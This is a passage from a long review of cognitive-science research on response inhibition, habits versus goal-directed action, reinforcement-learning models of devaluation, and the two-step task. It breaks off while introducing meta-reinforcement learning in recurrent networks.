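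Verbruggen and Logan found that people improved more slowly at pressing for those words after the change of rule than they had at the start of training, when every word was new. Some earlier learning was evidently getting in the way, since a lack of practice alone would not explain this difference. The effect was small. The learned link delayed the press by a few hundredths of a second but rarely prevented it, and people still pressed when they should on about 98 percent of trials.

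In an ordinary stop-signal task, links between particular items and stopping should be hard to learn, because the same arrow usually means go and only sometimes precedes a stop signal. When researchers always paired particular items with a stop signal, people again became slower to respond to them. *Should I Stop or Should I Go?*, which reviews these experiments, reports that in one of them the items also came to activate the brain network involved in stopping. The two tasks may therefore measure different things, with stopping more learned in the go/no-go task and more deliberate in the stop-signal task.

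People may also learn to expect a stop signal after certain items and slow down on purpose. Best, McLaren and Verbruggen (2019), in *Instructed and Acquired Contingencies in Response-Inhibition Tasks*, told one group which items went with stopping and left another group to find out. Both groups slowed down for those items, and afterwards both groups' expectations matched the actual pairings, so the slowing does not prove that stopping had become fully automatic. The learning seems to be about the act itself. Best and Verbruggen (2019), in *Does Learning Influence the Detection of Signals in a Response-Inhibition Task?*, found that people linked particular items to going or withholding but did not learn where on the screen each item's signal would appear.

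If stopping can become a practised response to a cue, a person who holds back may be overriding a habit or carrying out another one. Suppose the person at the desk no longer reaches for the crisps. They may still feel the old urge and resist it because they want to eat less, or they may have refused so often that they now hold back automatically when they see the bowl. One test is to give them a reason to eat, such as asking them to taste a new flavour for a friend. They should reach out easily if they were holding back for the sake of a goal, but hesitate or forget if refusing had become a habit. The same reasoning applies to the players in Watson and colleagues' task who failed to collect ice creams that had become valuable.

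### Is inhibition one ability?

People's scores on different inhibition tasks are mostly only weakly correlated, although psychologists often speak of inhibition as a single ability. *The Relations Among Inhibition and Interference Control Functions* (Friedman and Miyake, 2004) describes a study in which 49 older adults did four versions of the Stroop task. In this task, people must ignore one feature of a stimulus, such as the meaning of a colour word, and respond to another, such as the colour of its ink. Even between these versions of the same task, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.22.

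Friedman and Miyake gave nine tasks to 220 adults. Three required people to suppress a dominant response, as in the stop-signal task. Three required them to ignore distractions on the screen, and three to keep earlier material from disrupting their memory for newer material. No two tasks correlated above 0.23.

One reply is that unreliable tasks hide a common ability. If a person's score changes a lot from one half of a test to the other, it cannot correlate strongly with anything else. The standard formula is

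observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of task 1 × reliability of task 2)

Friedman and Miyake's stop-signal task had a reliability of 0.72 and their Stroop task had a reliability of 0.80, so a perfect correlation between the underlying abilities would produce a measured correlation of about 0.76. Even if these two tasks had produced the highest correlation in the study, 0.23, correcting for unreliability would raise it only to 0.30. Poor reliability was a greater problem for two of the memory tasks, whose original scores had reliabilities of 0.08 and 0.12.

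Friedman and Miyake put more weight on a different problem: people always inhibit something in particular, so each task also measures skills such as reading words or moving the eyes, which may obscure whatever the tasks share. They therefore used a statistical method to extract what several tasks have in common. By this measure, suppressing a response and ignoring distractions correlated at 0.67, but neither was related to resisting interference from memory (−0.04 and 0.05). They suggest that the first two may both depend on the ability to keep a goal firmly in mind. If so, some people who seem bad at stopping may be losing track of what they are trying to do.

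Rey-Mermet, Gade and Oberauer (2018), in *Should We Stop Thinking about Inhibition?*, compared younger and older adults on a larger set of tasks. The tasks had good reliability but correlated only weakly with one another. As in the earlier study, the researchers could separate suppressing a response from ignoring distractions, but these two factors explained little of people's performance. Older adults were worse at suppressing responses but better at ignoring distractions, which is hard to reconcile with a single ability that declines with age. The researchers question whether inhibition is a useful way to describe differences between people.

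Their critics could still object that the scores mix ability with strategy, since one person may answer quickly and make more mistakes while another is slow and careful. In 2022 slides, Rey-Mermet lists this objection along with low reliability, the use of difference scores and the difficulty of removing measurement error. She then returns to data from 107 of the young adults, who had done eleven tasks. Rey-Mermet, Singmann and Oberauer (2025) used a model of decision-making to address these problems, and concluded that neither measurement error nor differences in speed and caution explain why a common ability is so hard to find. The Psychonomic Society's *How attentional control got too much attention* suggests that attention may instead be a set of abilities that shift from task to task.

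A sample of 107 is small for this kind of analysis, so it could have missed a modest common ability. But more than one laboratory has found weak correlations. Hedge and colleagues cite seven studies in which performance on different control tasks was related inconsistently or not at all. A researcher who wants to know whether someone like Carla is slow to cancel a key press should measure that directly rather than infer it from how well she ignores distractions.

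### What stopping reveals about actions and goals

A successful stop shows that a current instruction can act in time to prevent a response, but it is weak evidence about whether the response was a habit. Someone who presses a key because an arrow points left is following an instruction from a few minutes earlier, and may be acting entirely to achieve a goal. A failed stop is just as ambiguous, because the stop signal can come too late, and the adjustable delay ensures that everyone fails about half the time. An experimenter still needs a devaluation test to learn whether the action depends on the value of its outcome.

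Inhibition tasks offer even less evidence about whether a person's goals are unified. The weak correlations concern how people's abilities compare, and someone with one settled set of goals can be good at some kinds of restraint and bad at others. A dieter may easily ignore an advertisement for cake but fail to pull back a hand already reaching for a slice, though both kinds of restraint would serve the same goal of losing weight. Conversely, the shop manager who is thrifty at work and reckless at cards might have excellent self-control in both places.

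## A simple model-free learner faces a worthless reward

Researchers have to infer from behaviour what a rat or a person has learned. With a learner that runs on a computer they know exactly, because they wrote the rule it learns by, and they can work out beforehand how it will behave in a devaluation test. Q-learning is one of the simplest model-free methods. It keeps one number, Q, for each action in each situation, which estimates how much reward will follow if the learner takes that action and then makes the best choices it can. After every action it corrects the number:

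new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next situation − old Q)

The learning rate α sets how much of the error the learner corrects in each update. The discount γ makes a reward count less for each step it is in the future.

A simulated rat can press a lever or rest. Resting gives a reward of 0.1 and ends the trial. Pressing gives no reward but drops a pellet into a tray, where the rat can eat it for a reward of 1 or leave it for nothing. Let α be 0.2 and γ be 0.9, and let the values of pressing and eating start at zero. The first time the rat presses and eats, the value of eating rises to 0.2. The value of pressing stays at zero because the rat had not yet learned, when it pressed, that the tray was worth anything. The second time it does so, the value of pressing rises to 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.036. If the rat tries both actions often enough, the value of eating settles at 1 and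 the value of pressing at 0.9.

The experimenter now removes the lever and feeds the rat pellets that make it ill, until the value it has learned for eating one is −1. The rat hasn't pressed the lever in the meantime, so the value of pressing is still 0.9. When the lever comes back, the rat compares 0.9 with 0.1 and presses. If a pellet arrived, the rat would leave it uneaten, much as real rats may press for a food they then refuse.

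A planner with the same experience considers what would follow from pressing the lever. Pressing brings a pellet, which it can eat for −1 or leave for 0. Leaving it is better, so pressing is worth 0.9 × 0 = 0. Resting is worth 0.1, so the planner rests. This assumes the planner applies what it learned about pellets in one session to the pellets it expects in the other. If it treated the sessions as separate situations, with bad pellets in one and good pellets in the other, it would press the lever without making any planning error.

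### The same decline for both foods

In the extinction test the lever delivers nothing, so each press takes a fifth off its value:

value of pressing after *n* unrewarded presses = 0.9 × 0.8ⁿ

After nine presses the value is 0.121, still above the value of resting. After ten it is 0.097, and the rat stops. An experimenter who tested only this rat might well conclude that it stopped because it disliked the food that had made it ill.

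A second simulated rat, whose pellets never made it ill, learns the same values and also stops after ten presses. The difference in pressing between the devalued food and the other food, which measures goal-directed control, is therefore zero. The learning rate determines how quickly the rats stop. With α at 0.5, both would stop after four presses. Experimenters withhold pellets during the test because the two rats would soon behave differently if the lever still delivered them.

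### Storing where an action leads

In 1993 Peter Dayan described a learner that falls between these two, using what he called the successor representation. For each action it stores a prediction of which situations will follow, giving less weight to those further off. It stores the worth of each situation separately and multiplies the two:

value of an action = sum over situations of (predicted visits × worth)

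The successor learner learns its predictions much as Q-learning learns values, by correcting them a little after each step. In the example, pressing predicts eating a pellet with a weight of 0.9, so pressing is worth 0.9 when eating is worth 1. When the value of eating drops to −1, the value of pressing drops to −0.9 and the rat rests. The planner valued pressing at 0 because it could consider leaving the pellet uneaten. The successor learner learned its predictions when it ate every pellet, so it still predicts eating this one.

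This learner passes the devaluation test without working through any sequence of steps. It also meets the belief and desire criteria for goal-directed action, since its choice depends on expecting a pellet and on what a pellet is worth now. But the expectation can be out of date. Suppose a lever opens a left-hand tunnel that leads to food, and a chain opens a right-hand tunnel that leads to an empty box. The experimenter swaps the far ends of the tunnels and lets the rat explore them from their entrances, with no access to the lever or chain. A planner can combine what it knows about the chain with what it has learned about the tunnels, and pull the chain. The successor learner's stored prediction is still that the lever leads to food, so it presses the lever.

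| Learner | What it stores about an action | After the food loses its worth | After the route to the food changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached values | One number | Keeps its old choice | Keeps its old choice |
| Successor representation | A prediction of what will eventually follow | Changes its choice | Keeps its old choice |
| Planner | The next step, and the step after that | Changes its choice | Changes its choice |

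Ida Momennejad and colleagues used this contrast to test people in 2017. Volunteers learned two chains of three situations that ended in different amounts of money, then gained new experience from the middle of each chain onwards. In one condition the payments at the two ends had swapped, and in another the middle situations led to the opposite ends. Either change made the other starting point the better one. People revised their preference in both conditions, but more when the payments had moved than when the routes had. Neither a pure planner nor a pure successor learner would show this pattern, so the researchers concluded that people combine the two methods.

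### Trusting the more certain estimate

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) proposes that the brain has both a planner and a store of cached values, and that habits are actions chosen by cached value. In this account, when the two systems give different values for an action, the brain uses the more certain estimate. Certainty here means how precisely a system has estimated the odds of reward. A lever that delivers a reward half the time is risky, but a rat that knows those odds precisely is not uncertain about the lever's value.

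The theory explains why practice shifts control from one system to the other. A planner uses scarce experience well, because a single discovery about the pellet immediately changes its estimate of every action that leads to it. Learning updates cached values only one step back at a time, which is why the cached value of pressing was still zero after the simulated rat's first pellet. The planner's estimates are therefore more certain early in training. But a brain can't search every branch of a large tree, and Daw and colleagues assume that each step of planning adds some error. Looking up a cached value adds none. After enough practice, the cached value of pressing becomes the more reliable estimate, and the rat stops responding to devaluation.

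Their simulations also reproduced two exceptions. When a rat learns two actions for two foods, it gets less experience with each, and old experience loses relevance because the task might have changed. The cached values therefore never become as reliable as planning, and the rat stays goal-directed. Going to the food tray also stays sensitive to devaluation, because it is only one step from eating and planning it involves less error. The evidence from real rats was weaker for this second exception. In the experiment that Daw and colleagues reproduce, the effect was significant only when the control rats were pooled with two groups of brain-damaged rats.

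Some rats must taste a food in a new state, such as thirst, before they change how hard they work for it. The usual explanation is that they have to learn what the food is now worth. Daw and colleagues suggest instead that tasting makes the planner's existing estimates more certain, which lets the planner take over from the cached values. Their theory therefore predicts that rats whose caching system has been disabled will change how hard they work without tasting the food first.

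In this account both systems pursue the same rewards. A rat that presses for food it dislikes is relying on an old estimate and has not acquired a second goal. The account depends heavily, though, on the assumed error in planning, which Daw and colleagues did not measure but chose to match the general pattern of results. Keramati and colleagues later obtained a similar shift by making deliberation slow instead of inaccurate.

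### Habits as repetition

A cached value is a record of reward. Thorndike, whose law of effect makes reward the source of habits, also proposed a law of exercise, which holds that people and animals become more likely to do something simply by doing it. The psychologist Elliot Ludvig, interviewed for The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition, not reward* (2019), had not heard of this second law until after his doctorate. He, Kevin Miller and Amitai Shenhav built a model of it in *Habits without values* (2019). Each time the agent takes an action, its habit strength in that situation moves towards 1, whatever the result:

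new strength = old strength + α × (1 − old strength)

The strengths of the actions it did not take move towards 0.

Devaluation does not directly change habit strength, just as it did not directly change the cached value. In extinction, with a learning rate of 0.2, ten unrewarded presses lower a cached value from 0.9 to about 0.1 but raise a habit strength from 0.9 to about 0.99. An agent with only habits of this kind would never stop pressing, and it would have had no reason to prefer the lever in the first place. The model therefore includes a goal-directed system that learns from reward. The habit system records every action the agent takes, including those the goal-directed system chose, so an action repeated for its reward gradually becomes a habit.

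*Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, by Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, describes a simulation in which action A was rewarded half the time and action B never was. After 1,000 trials, the odds switched. The goal-directed system soon favoured B, but the habit system kept favouring A until the agent had been choosing B consistently for some time. The Carney Institute for Brain Science (2019) reports the same contrast between simulated rats. Those with little training switched to the newly rewarded lever, while those with extensive training stuck with the old one.

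Miller and colleagues also draw on evidence from the brain. Damage to different areas can remove either habits or goal-directed control while sparing the other. If habits were model-free and goal-directed actions model-based, signals of the two kinds of learning should be equally separate, but brain scans show that they largely overlap, mostly in regions that support goal-directed behaviour. They suggest that model-free and model-based values both belong to the goal-directed system and that habits use neither. More recently, Technology Networks reported that neuroscientists at University College London had identified a second dopamine-based learning system, which reinforces repeated actions whatever their outcome. This gives the proposal a possible mechanism, but it doesn't show that habits never use reward as well.

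The two theories imply different ways to break a habit. Shenhav told The Brown Daily Herald that if habits rest on values, learning that an outcome has become worse should be enough to change them, whereas if they rest on repetition, the person has to practise doing something else. Wendy Wood, who studies everyday habits, told the newspaper that the model shows what is possible and that researchers now have to show how it works in daily life.

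Other accounts separate habits from values differently. Hayden and Niv's *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* describes an alternative in which reward directly adjusts how likely an animal is to take each action, without the animal storing what any action is worth. In *Hierarchical Action Control*, one memory links stimuli to responses and a separate memory for incentives evaluates them, so an animal selects an action or sequence, evaluates it and then carries it out. A learner of the kind Hayden and Niv describe would press for the devalued pellet just as a cached-value learner or a repetition learner would, so a devaluation test could not distinguish the three.

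### People who repeat their mistakes

Researchers usually use cached values to explain how people learn from reward. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, argues that two other processes can together look like value learning. She analysed seven datasets from 594 people, including children and people with schizophrenia. Six of the datasets used the main task. In each block, people saw two to six pictures, such as a cat and a cow, and learned by trial and error which of three keys was correct for each. Each picture appeared 10 to 15 times, and the feedback was always truthful.

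Each picture has one correct key and two wrong ones. Suppose a value learner presses the left key for the cat and learns that it is wrong. If it makes another mistake on the cat, it should be more likely to press the other wrong key, because the left one has lost value. People did tend to avoid their earlier mistakes when they had two or three pictures to learn. With six pictures, this tendency vanished in four of the five datasets that included that many. In two datasets, when people made an error late in learning with many pictures, they tended to press the wrong key they had already pressed more often for that picture.

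Collins explains the results with a mixture of two processes:

chance of pressing a key = *w* × choice from working memory + (1 − *w*) × choice from a slow process

Working memory stores a correct answer at once but soon loses it, and its share *w* shrinks when there are more pictures than a person can keep in mind. For someone who can hold three, six pictures halve it. In earlier versions of the model, the slow process learned values. Collins replaced it with a habit process that strengthens the link between picture and key after every press, right or wrong. If the link has a strength of 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, a wrong press lowers it to 0.45 in a value learner but raises it to 0.55 in the habit process. In the best-fitting version, a wrong press still strengthened the link, but the increase could be smaller than after a correct press.

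This model fitted better than models with value learning in all six datasets from the main task, and in the seventh, in which 34 people received misleading feedback on some trials. A value learner that ignores errors altogether also fitted worse. Even with six pictures, working memory steers people away from some of their past mistakes, so the slow process has to push them back towards those mistakes to cancel this out. Collins also tried letting the learned values fade, allowing for a favourite key, and removing working memory whenever there were too many pictures. None of these changes made the value models fit as well.

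On its own, the habit process can't learn which key is right. When Collins simulated it in a simpler game with two options, it chose at random no matter how much better one option was. When half of the choices came from a crude memory of the latest rewards, the agent picked the better option more often, and the habit process learned to repeat those choices, so its preferences came to resemble those of a value learner. In many two-option experiments, researchers could therefore mistake repetition for learning from reward.

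### Whether learned values still matter

Collins doesn't rule out value learning. A model combining working memory, habit and value learning could also reproduce the pattern of errors, although it fitted less well once she allowed for its extra complexity. She suggests that people may learn values that have little influence on their choices in this task. Her habit process also differs from a habit as devaluation studies define it. It learns without using outcomes, but none of the seven datasets tested whether people would keep pressing a key after its outcome had lost its value.

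Later models of the same task still include value learning. In *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning*, Bera, Fengler and colleagues (2026) analysed how quickly people responded as well as which keys they pressed. When they simulated their model without value learning, its choices no longer matched people's accuracy and its responses were too slow. But value learning was the only slow learning process in the model, and they did not try a habit process in its place. The simulations show that people need some slow form of learning, which Collins would accept.

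Their other result is harder to explain by habit alone. After the main task, people saw pairs of pictures from different blocks and had to choose the one that had earned more reward. By then, working memory could no longer help them. Values that Bera and colleagues had estimated from only the learning phase predicted these choices well. A record of which keys someone pressed doesn't directly show how much reward each picture earned. But people were choosing between pictures, not keys, so they may have learned how rewarding each picture was without using that knowledge to decide which key to press.

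Brain recordings also don't show whether people are learning values or habits. In *Neural decision dynamics underlying reinforcement learning and working memory*, Pedersen, Frogner and colleagues (2026) recorded electrical brain activity from 510 people doing the task. A signal that builds up before a response was more closely related to slowly learned values when there were more pictures to learn. However, these values came from a model that assumed value learning, and habit strength would also grow with practice. Hayden and Niv similarly argue that brain signals that appear to track value may actually track attention, preference or a planned movement.

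Evidence from other tasks supports the memory half of Collins's account more clearly than the habit half. In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, people chose repeatedly among four options worth 1 to 100 points. The best description of their choices was that the latest reward replaced the chosen option's stored value. If an option had been worth 60 and now gave 20, its value became 20 at once. This differs from the gradual updating of the standard model, but it still depends on reward. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) likewise question whether a few gradually updated numbers can sum up a person's past rewards. The paper's co-authors include Daw and Miller, who had taken opposite views of habit.

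Testing the habit half requires separating how often people choose something from how rewarding it is. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) did this with two tasks in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, following a plan they had submitted for review in advance. The more often people had made a choice during training, the stronger their habit was at test. This kind of habit had little relation to the kind that value-based tests measure, so people who readily repeat old choices may not be the ones who keep working for a worthless reward.

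## The two-step task: inferring planning from choices

In the snack experiments, researchers devalued one outcome once for each person, so they had one chance to see whether that person adjusted. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task that offers a new chance on almost every trial, because the value of what a choice leads to keeps changing.

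In the first step of each trial, the player chooses between two symbols. One usually leads to a pink screen and the other to a blue screen, but on 30 percent of trials a symbol leads to the other one's usual screen. Daw and colleagues call the usual route a common transition and the unusual one a rare transition. In the second step, the player chooses between two more symbols on the screen they reached. Each of the four second-step symbols has its own chance of paying out money. These chances drift independently between 25 and 75 percent, so players have to keep learning which symbols are worth choosing. The chances of common and rare transitions stay the same.

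### A win by the rare route

Suppose symbol X usually leads to the pink screen and symbol Y to the blue one. A player chooses X, lands on the blue screen by a rare transition, picks a symbol there and wins a reward. A simple model-free learner credits X, because choosing X ended in a reward, and becomes more likely to choose X again. A planner credits the symbol chosen on the blue screen. Y is the best way back to that symbol, so the planner becomes more likely to switch to Y.

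Let both learners start with every value at 0.5 and correct 40 percent of each error. After the win, the model-free learner values X at 0.7 and still values Y at 0.5. The planner now values the best blue symbol at 0.7 and the best pink one at 0.5, so

planner's value of X = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56

planner's value of Y = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64

After a common transition the two learners change in the same direction, so only rare transitions separate them.

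| Last trial | Model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | More likely to repeat the first choice | More likely to repeat it |
| Common transition, no win | Less likely | Less likely |
| Rare transition, win | More likely | Less likely |
| Rare transition, no win | Less likely | More likely |

The task tests the belief criterion well, because a planner's choice depends on knowing where each symbol leads. It tests the desire criterion less directly, because the chance of winning money changes but players want the money throughout.

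### A mixture in 17 people

Daw and colleagues tested 17 adults on 201 trials each. Before the test, they told the participants that each first-stage symbol usually led to one particular screen, without saying which, and let them practise for 50 trials with other symbols.

Winning made the players more likely to repeat their first choice, as model-free learning predicts, and the effect was larger after a common transition than after a rare one, as planning predicts. Winning had a positive effect in 14 of the 17 players, and the transition changed that effect in the direction planning predicts in 10.

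To estimate how much each process contributed, the researchers fitted a model that blends the two values:

value of a first choice = *w* × planner's value + (1 − *w*) × model-free value

The median weight on planning was 0.39, and the middle half of players ranged from 0.29 to 0.59. In the example above, a player with a weight of 0.39 would value X at about 0.65 and Y at about 0.55. They would lean towards repeating X, but only half as strongly as a pure model-free learner. The blend fitted the pooled choices better than either process alone.

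It is easy to read too much into the weight. The model blends both values on every trial, but someone who planned on some trials and repeated successful choices on others could end up with a similar weight. Planning may also have happened before the choice. Daw and colleagues suggest that a planner could train a model-free system, which would store the actions the planner selected and later produce them without further planning. This resembles the Dyna technique, in which an agent trains its cached values on rehearsed experience.

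### Habits that resemble planning

A player can produce the planner's pattern without working out where any choice leads. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) showed this in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* by simulating several artificial agents on both the original task and a simplified version. In the simplified version, the agent chooses between actions A and B, which lead to places *a* and *b* respectively on 80 percent of trials, and then has no further choice to make. One place gives a reward 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and these probabilities swap from time to time.

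One of their agents treats the end of the last trial as a cue for the next choice. Through ordinary model-free learning, it comes to choose A after a reward in *a* or a failure in *b*, and B after a reward in *b* or a failure in *a*. If it chooses A, reaches *b* by a rare transition and is rewarded, it next chooses B, as a planner would. But this is a learned habit with an unusually informative cue. The agent responds to "reward in *b*" by choosing B, without predicting where B leads.

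Researchers can distinguish this agent from a planner by examining the influence of earlier trials, because only the last trial affects its choice, whereas a planner's values reflect several. A second agent is harder to distinguish. It keeps a running estimate of which place currently gives more reward and has a fixed response to each possibility. Its choices resembled a planner's even when Akam and colleagues examined the influence of earlier trials. They could still tell the two apart by fitting a model of each to the choices, but a researcher can do this only after thinking of the alternative strategy.

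Another problem with the simplified task was that even the simplest model-free learner showed the planner's pattern. When this learner strongly preferred one action, that action was usually the better one, so common transitions tended to end in a win and rare ones in a failure. A planner repeats its choice after both kinds of trial. The learner also repeated its choice, but because it already preferred that action before the trial. Akam and colleagues removed this false sign of planning by taking into account whether each choice had been the better one.

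An animal would have good reason to find such shortcuts in the simplified task, where a planner won on 64.9 percent of trials and the simplest model-free learner on 59.4 percent. The agent that tracked the better place did about as well as the planner. Planning brought no advantage in the original task, where the planner won on 55.7 percent of trials, the simple learner on 55.8 percent, and an agent choosing at random on 50 percent. The 17 adults therefore had little to gain from planning, and a modest weight on it need not mean that they were bad at it.

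Despite these simulations, Akam and colleagues still consider the evidence strong that people plan when they know the task's structure in advance. In the original task, the location of the last reward is also a poor guide to the next choice, so the first agent showed only a weak version of the planner's pattern. The risk of mistaking another strategy for planning is greater with animals, which may practise long enough to learn a useful cue.

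One remedy, used in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, is to occasionally swap the common and rare transitions. After a reward in *b*, the better choice is then sometimes B and sometimes A, so a fixed response to the location of reward no longer works. The swap would also reveal a successor learner, which would keep using its stored predictions of where each action leads until it had relearned them.

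### Plans that resemble habits

The opposite error is also possible. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, simulated agents that always planned but misunderstood the task. One believed that a particular first symbol was unlucky and halved the value of whatever came after it. Another learned more from common transitions, correcting 80 percent of the error after them but only 20 percent after rare ones. The standard analysis classed both agents as mixtures of planning and model-free learning.

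If all the second agent's values start at 0.5, a win after a common transition gives the first-step option it chose an advantage of 0.16. A win after a rare transition gives the other option an advantage of only 0.04. On average, then, a win makes the agent more likely to repeat its choice, which the analysis counts as model-free learning even though the agent planned every time.

Feher da Silva and Hare suspected that many human players were similarly confused. They kept the original probabilities but explained the task through a story about magic carpets or spaceships that gave a reason for the rare transitions, such as strong winds forcing a carpet to land on the wrong mountain. Across the 45 people who played the two versions, the median weight on planning was 0.76 with carpets and 0.79 with spaceships. It was 0.39 in the original experiment and 0.27 in a replication with 206 people.

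The 2020 paper *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* develops the argument. The researchers had set out to study habits, as they explain in a short account of the work, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* Their first players responded to rewards in ways that neither model-free learning nor correct planning could explain, so the researchers rewrote the instructions. To their surprise, this removed all evidence of model-free learning.

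That conclusion has proved too strong. Luna, Vadillo and Luque (2023), in *Model-free decision making resists improved instructions and is enhanced by stimulus-response associations*, repeated the carpet experiment and confirmed that better instructions lead to more planning. But winning still made people more likely to repeat their first choice, whatever the transition. This effect grew when the researchers kept each symbol on the same side of the screen, which made it easier to link a symbol with a movement. Fixing the symbols in place would not obviously make people misunderstand the task more, so the larger effect suggests that stimulus-response learning contributes to their choices.

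Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022), in *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, gave people a simplified two-step task and let them discover how it worked without explanation. In the first session of 300 trials, the choices of 67 healthy volunteers looked model-free. By the third session, only 10 of them were measurably using a model of the task. The researchers then explained the structure to some of the volunteers, and planning increased sharply. They also considered three kinds of planner with mistaken beliefs, but these described the uninstructed choices worse than the standard models did.

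The volunteers learned part of the structure early on. At the second step they only had to press the key for whichever circle lit up, and in the first session they took 399 milliseconds after a common transition and 514 after a rare one. They were evidently prepared for the usual result of their first choice, but they showed no clear sign of using that knowledge when they next chose. People can therefore learn what an action leads to without using it to decide whether to act.

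In the same experiment, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder planned less than healthy volunteers before the explanation, but afterwards planning increased by a similar amount in both groups. The patients' poor performance on the uninstructed task thus seems to reflect difficulty in discovering its structure more than an inability to plan with it. To distinguish planning from habits that resemble it, Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues also tried reversing the transitions from time to time, but that version was too hard for most of the 42 healthy people who played it.

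### Do planners make fewer slips?

If the two-step task and the slips-of-action task measure the same thing, people who plan in one should respond to devaluation in the other. Sjoerds and colleagues gave 28 volunteers both tasks. They excluded three volunteers from the comparison whose responses suggested that they had not understood the slips task or had not paid attention.

Among the remaining 25, those whose choices followed the planner's values more closely were more sensitive to devaluation (rank correlation 0.43), but a straight line through the scores accounted for only 5.5 percent of the variation. The strength of model-free learning was not significantly correlated with devaluation sensitivity (0.17, p = 0.205), and the small correlation was in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected.

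The positive result also came from an unexpected part of the slips task. Better planners responded more often to boxes that were still valuable (0.48), but they did not reliably make fewer slips on the devalued ones (−0.12, p = 0.279). Planning in the two-step task was therefore associated more with remembering and producing the right response than with holding back a wrong one. Visual short-term memory may partly explain the link, since it was related to goal-directed behaviour in both tasks.

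With 25 people, a correlation of 0.43 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.71. Unreliable scores would also weaken the observed agreement, as they do between inhibition tasks. Shahar, Hauser and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates*, tried to make the planning score more stable by analysing both what people chose and how quickly. The two tasks may agree better than this comparison suggests, but a researcher cannot use a person's score on one to predict how often they will slip on the other.

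The effects of practice give another reason to doubt that the model-free score measures habit. Habits should strengthen with practice, so players should come to rely less on planning. Grosskurth, Bach and colleagues (2019), in *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control*, gave 20 people five sessions of the two-step task and found no such shift. In the study by Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues, uninstructed volunteers if anything planned more with experience.

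Nebe and colleagues, who found that habits based on repetition had little relation to value-based measures, used a version of the task without rare transitions. Players started from one of two screens, each with its own pair of spaceships. Spaceships A and C always flew to one alien, and B and D to another. If A had just led to a good reward, a model-free learner would favour A but learn nothing about C, while a planner would favour C as well. This design measures whether people carry knowledge from one starting point to another, which is different from whether they will stop a practised response.

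Planning may also be more than one skill. Holton (2024), in *Mechanisms of Goal Commitment and Pursuit*, tested people with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain near the midline. The damage did not impair their planning in the two-step task, but it did in a board game where players try to get four pieces in a row. The patients could still imagine future positions fairly well, but they more often overlooked relevant features of the board. The two-step task has only two options at each step, so there is little to overlook.

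### When past reward chooses the goal

This section has so far described planning and model-free learning as competing ways to choose an action. Cushman and Morris (2015), in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, propose that people use model-free learning to select a goal based on past reward, then use planning to find a way to reach it. This would save effort, because a person could plan a route without first comparing every place they might go.

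Their experiment separated the goal from the action. Suppose two buttons usually lead to a blue room and two others to a red room, while all four are equally likely to lead, occasionally, to a green room. A player presses a button for the blue room, ends up in the green room and wins. A planner has no reason to change its preference, because it has learned nothing about the blue room and every button is as likely as the others to lead to the green one. The game then offers the two buttons that were not shown on the last trial, one for blue and one for red. A learner that credits individual buttons has no reason to prefer either. People nevertheless tended to choose the one for blue, as though the win had rewarded the goal of reaching the blue room.

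Such a choice combines a habitual goal with flexible planning of how to reach it. The player would presumably stop pressing a button that no longer led to the blue room, but has not worked out whether the blue room is still the best place to go. A devaluation test that changed only the route would make this player look fully goal-directed. If past reward selects goals separately in each setting, it could also produce someone like the shop manager, who flexibly pursues profit at work and excitement at cards. Cushman and Morris studied one game in one setting, so their result suggests that this could happen but does not show that it does.

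A person can also persist with a goal they chose deliberately. Holton had people work towards a goal in stages and decide repeatedly whether to continue or switch to another goal that might bring more reward in the long run. People stuck with their current goal too often. As they pursued it, they became less sensitive to the value of the alternatives but stayed more sensitive to changes in their current goal.

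Holton attributes this to attention. In a spatial memory task between decisions, people who were more committed to their goal directed more attention to it. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower part of the same midline region, were less likely to persist. They abandoned goals at better moments and outperformed patients with damage elsewhere. More random choices did not explain the difference.

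Over-commitment of this kind can look like habit if an experimenter only improves the alternatives. Someone saving for a house may ignore a good rental because they are no longer looking at rentals, yet stop saving at once if the house burns down. To tell commitment from habit, the experimenter has to make the chosen goal worthless and see whether the person gives it up.

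## Networks trained without a model that learn to plan

Researchers who give the two-step task to an artificial network know how it learned, because they trained it themselves. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) used a model-free method to adjust a network's weights, the strengths of the connections between its units. They then froze the weights and tested the network on new games. The network switched its first choice after a win by the rare route, as a planner would.

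Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, proposed that the brain's prefrontal cortex learns in a similar way. In their account, dopamine slowly adjusts the connections there, and the activity running through those connections comes to carry out a second, faster kind of learning.

### Learning while the weights stay fixed

A network with frozen weights can still learn if it is recurrent, meaning that its activity at one step feeds into the next. The network in the two-step experiment also received its last choice and last reward as inputs. Suppose again that symbol X usually leads to the pink screen and Y to the blue one, and that one screen pays much more often than the other. A single unit could keep track of the better screen:

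new activity = 0.6 × old activity + 0.4 × evidence

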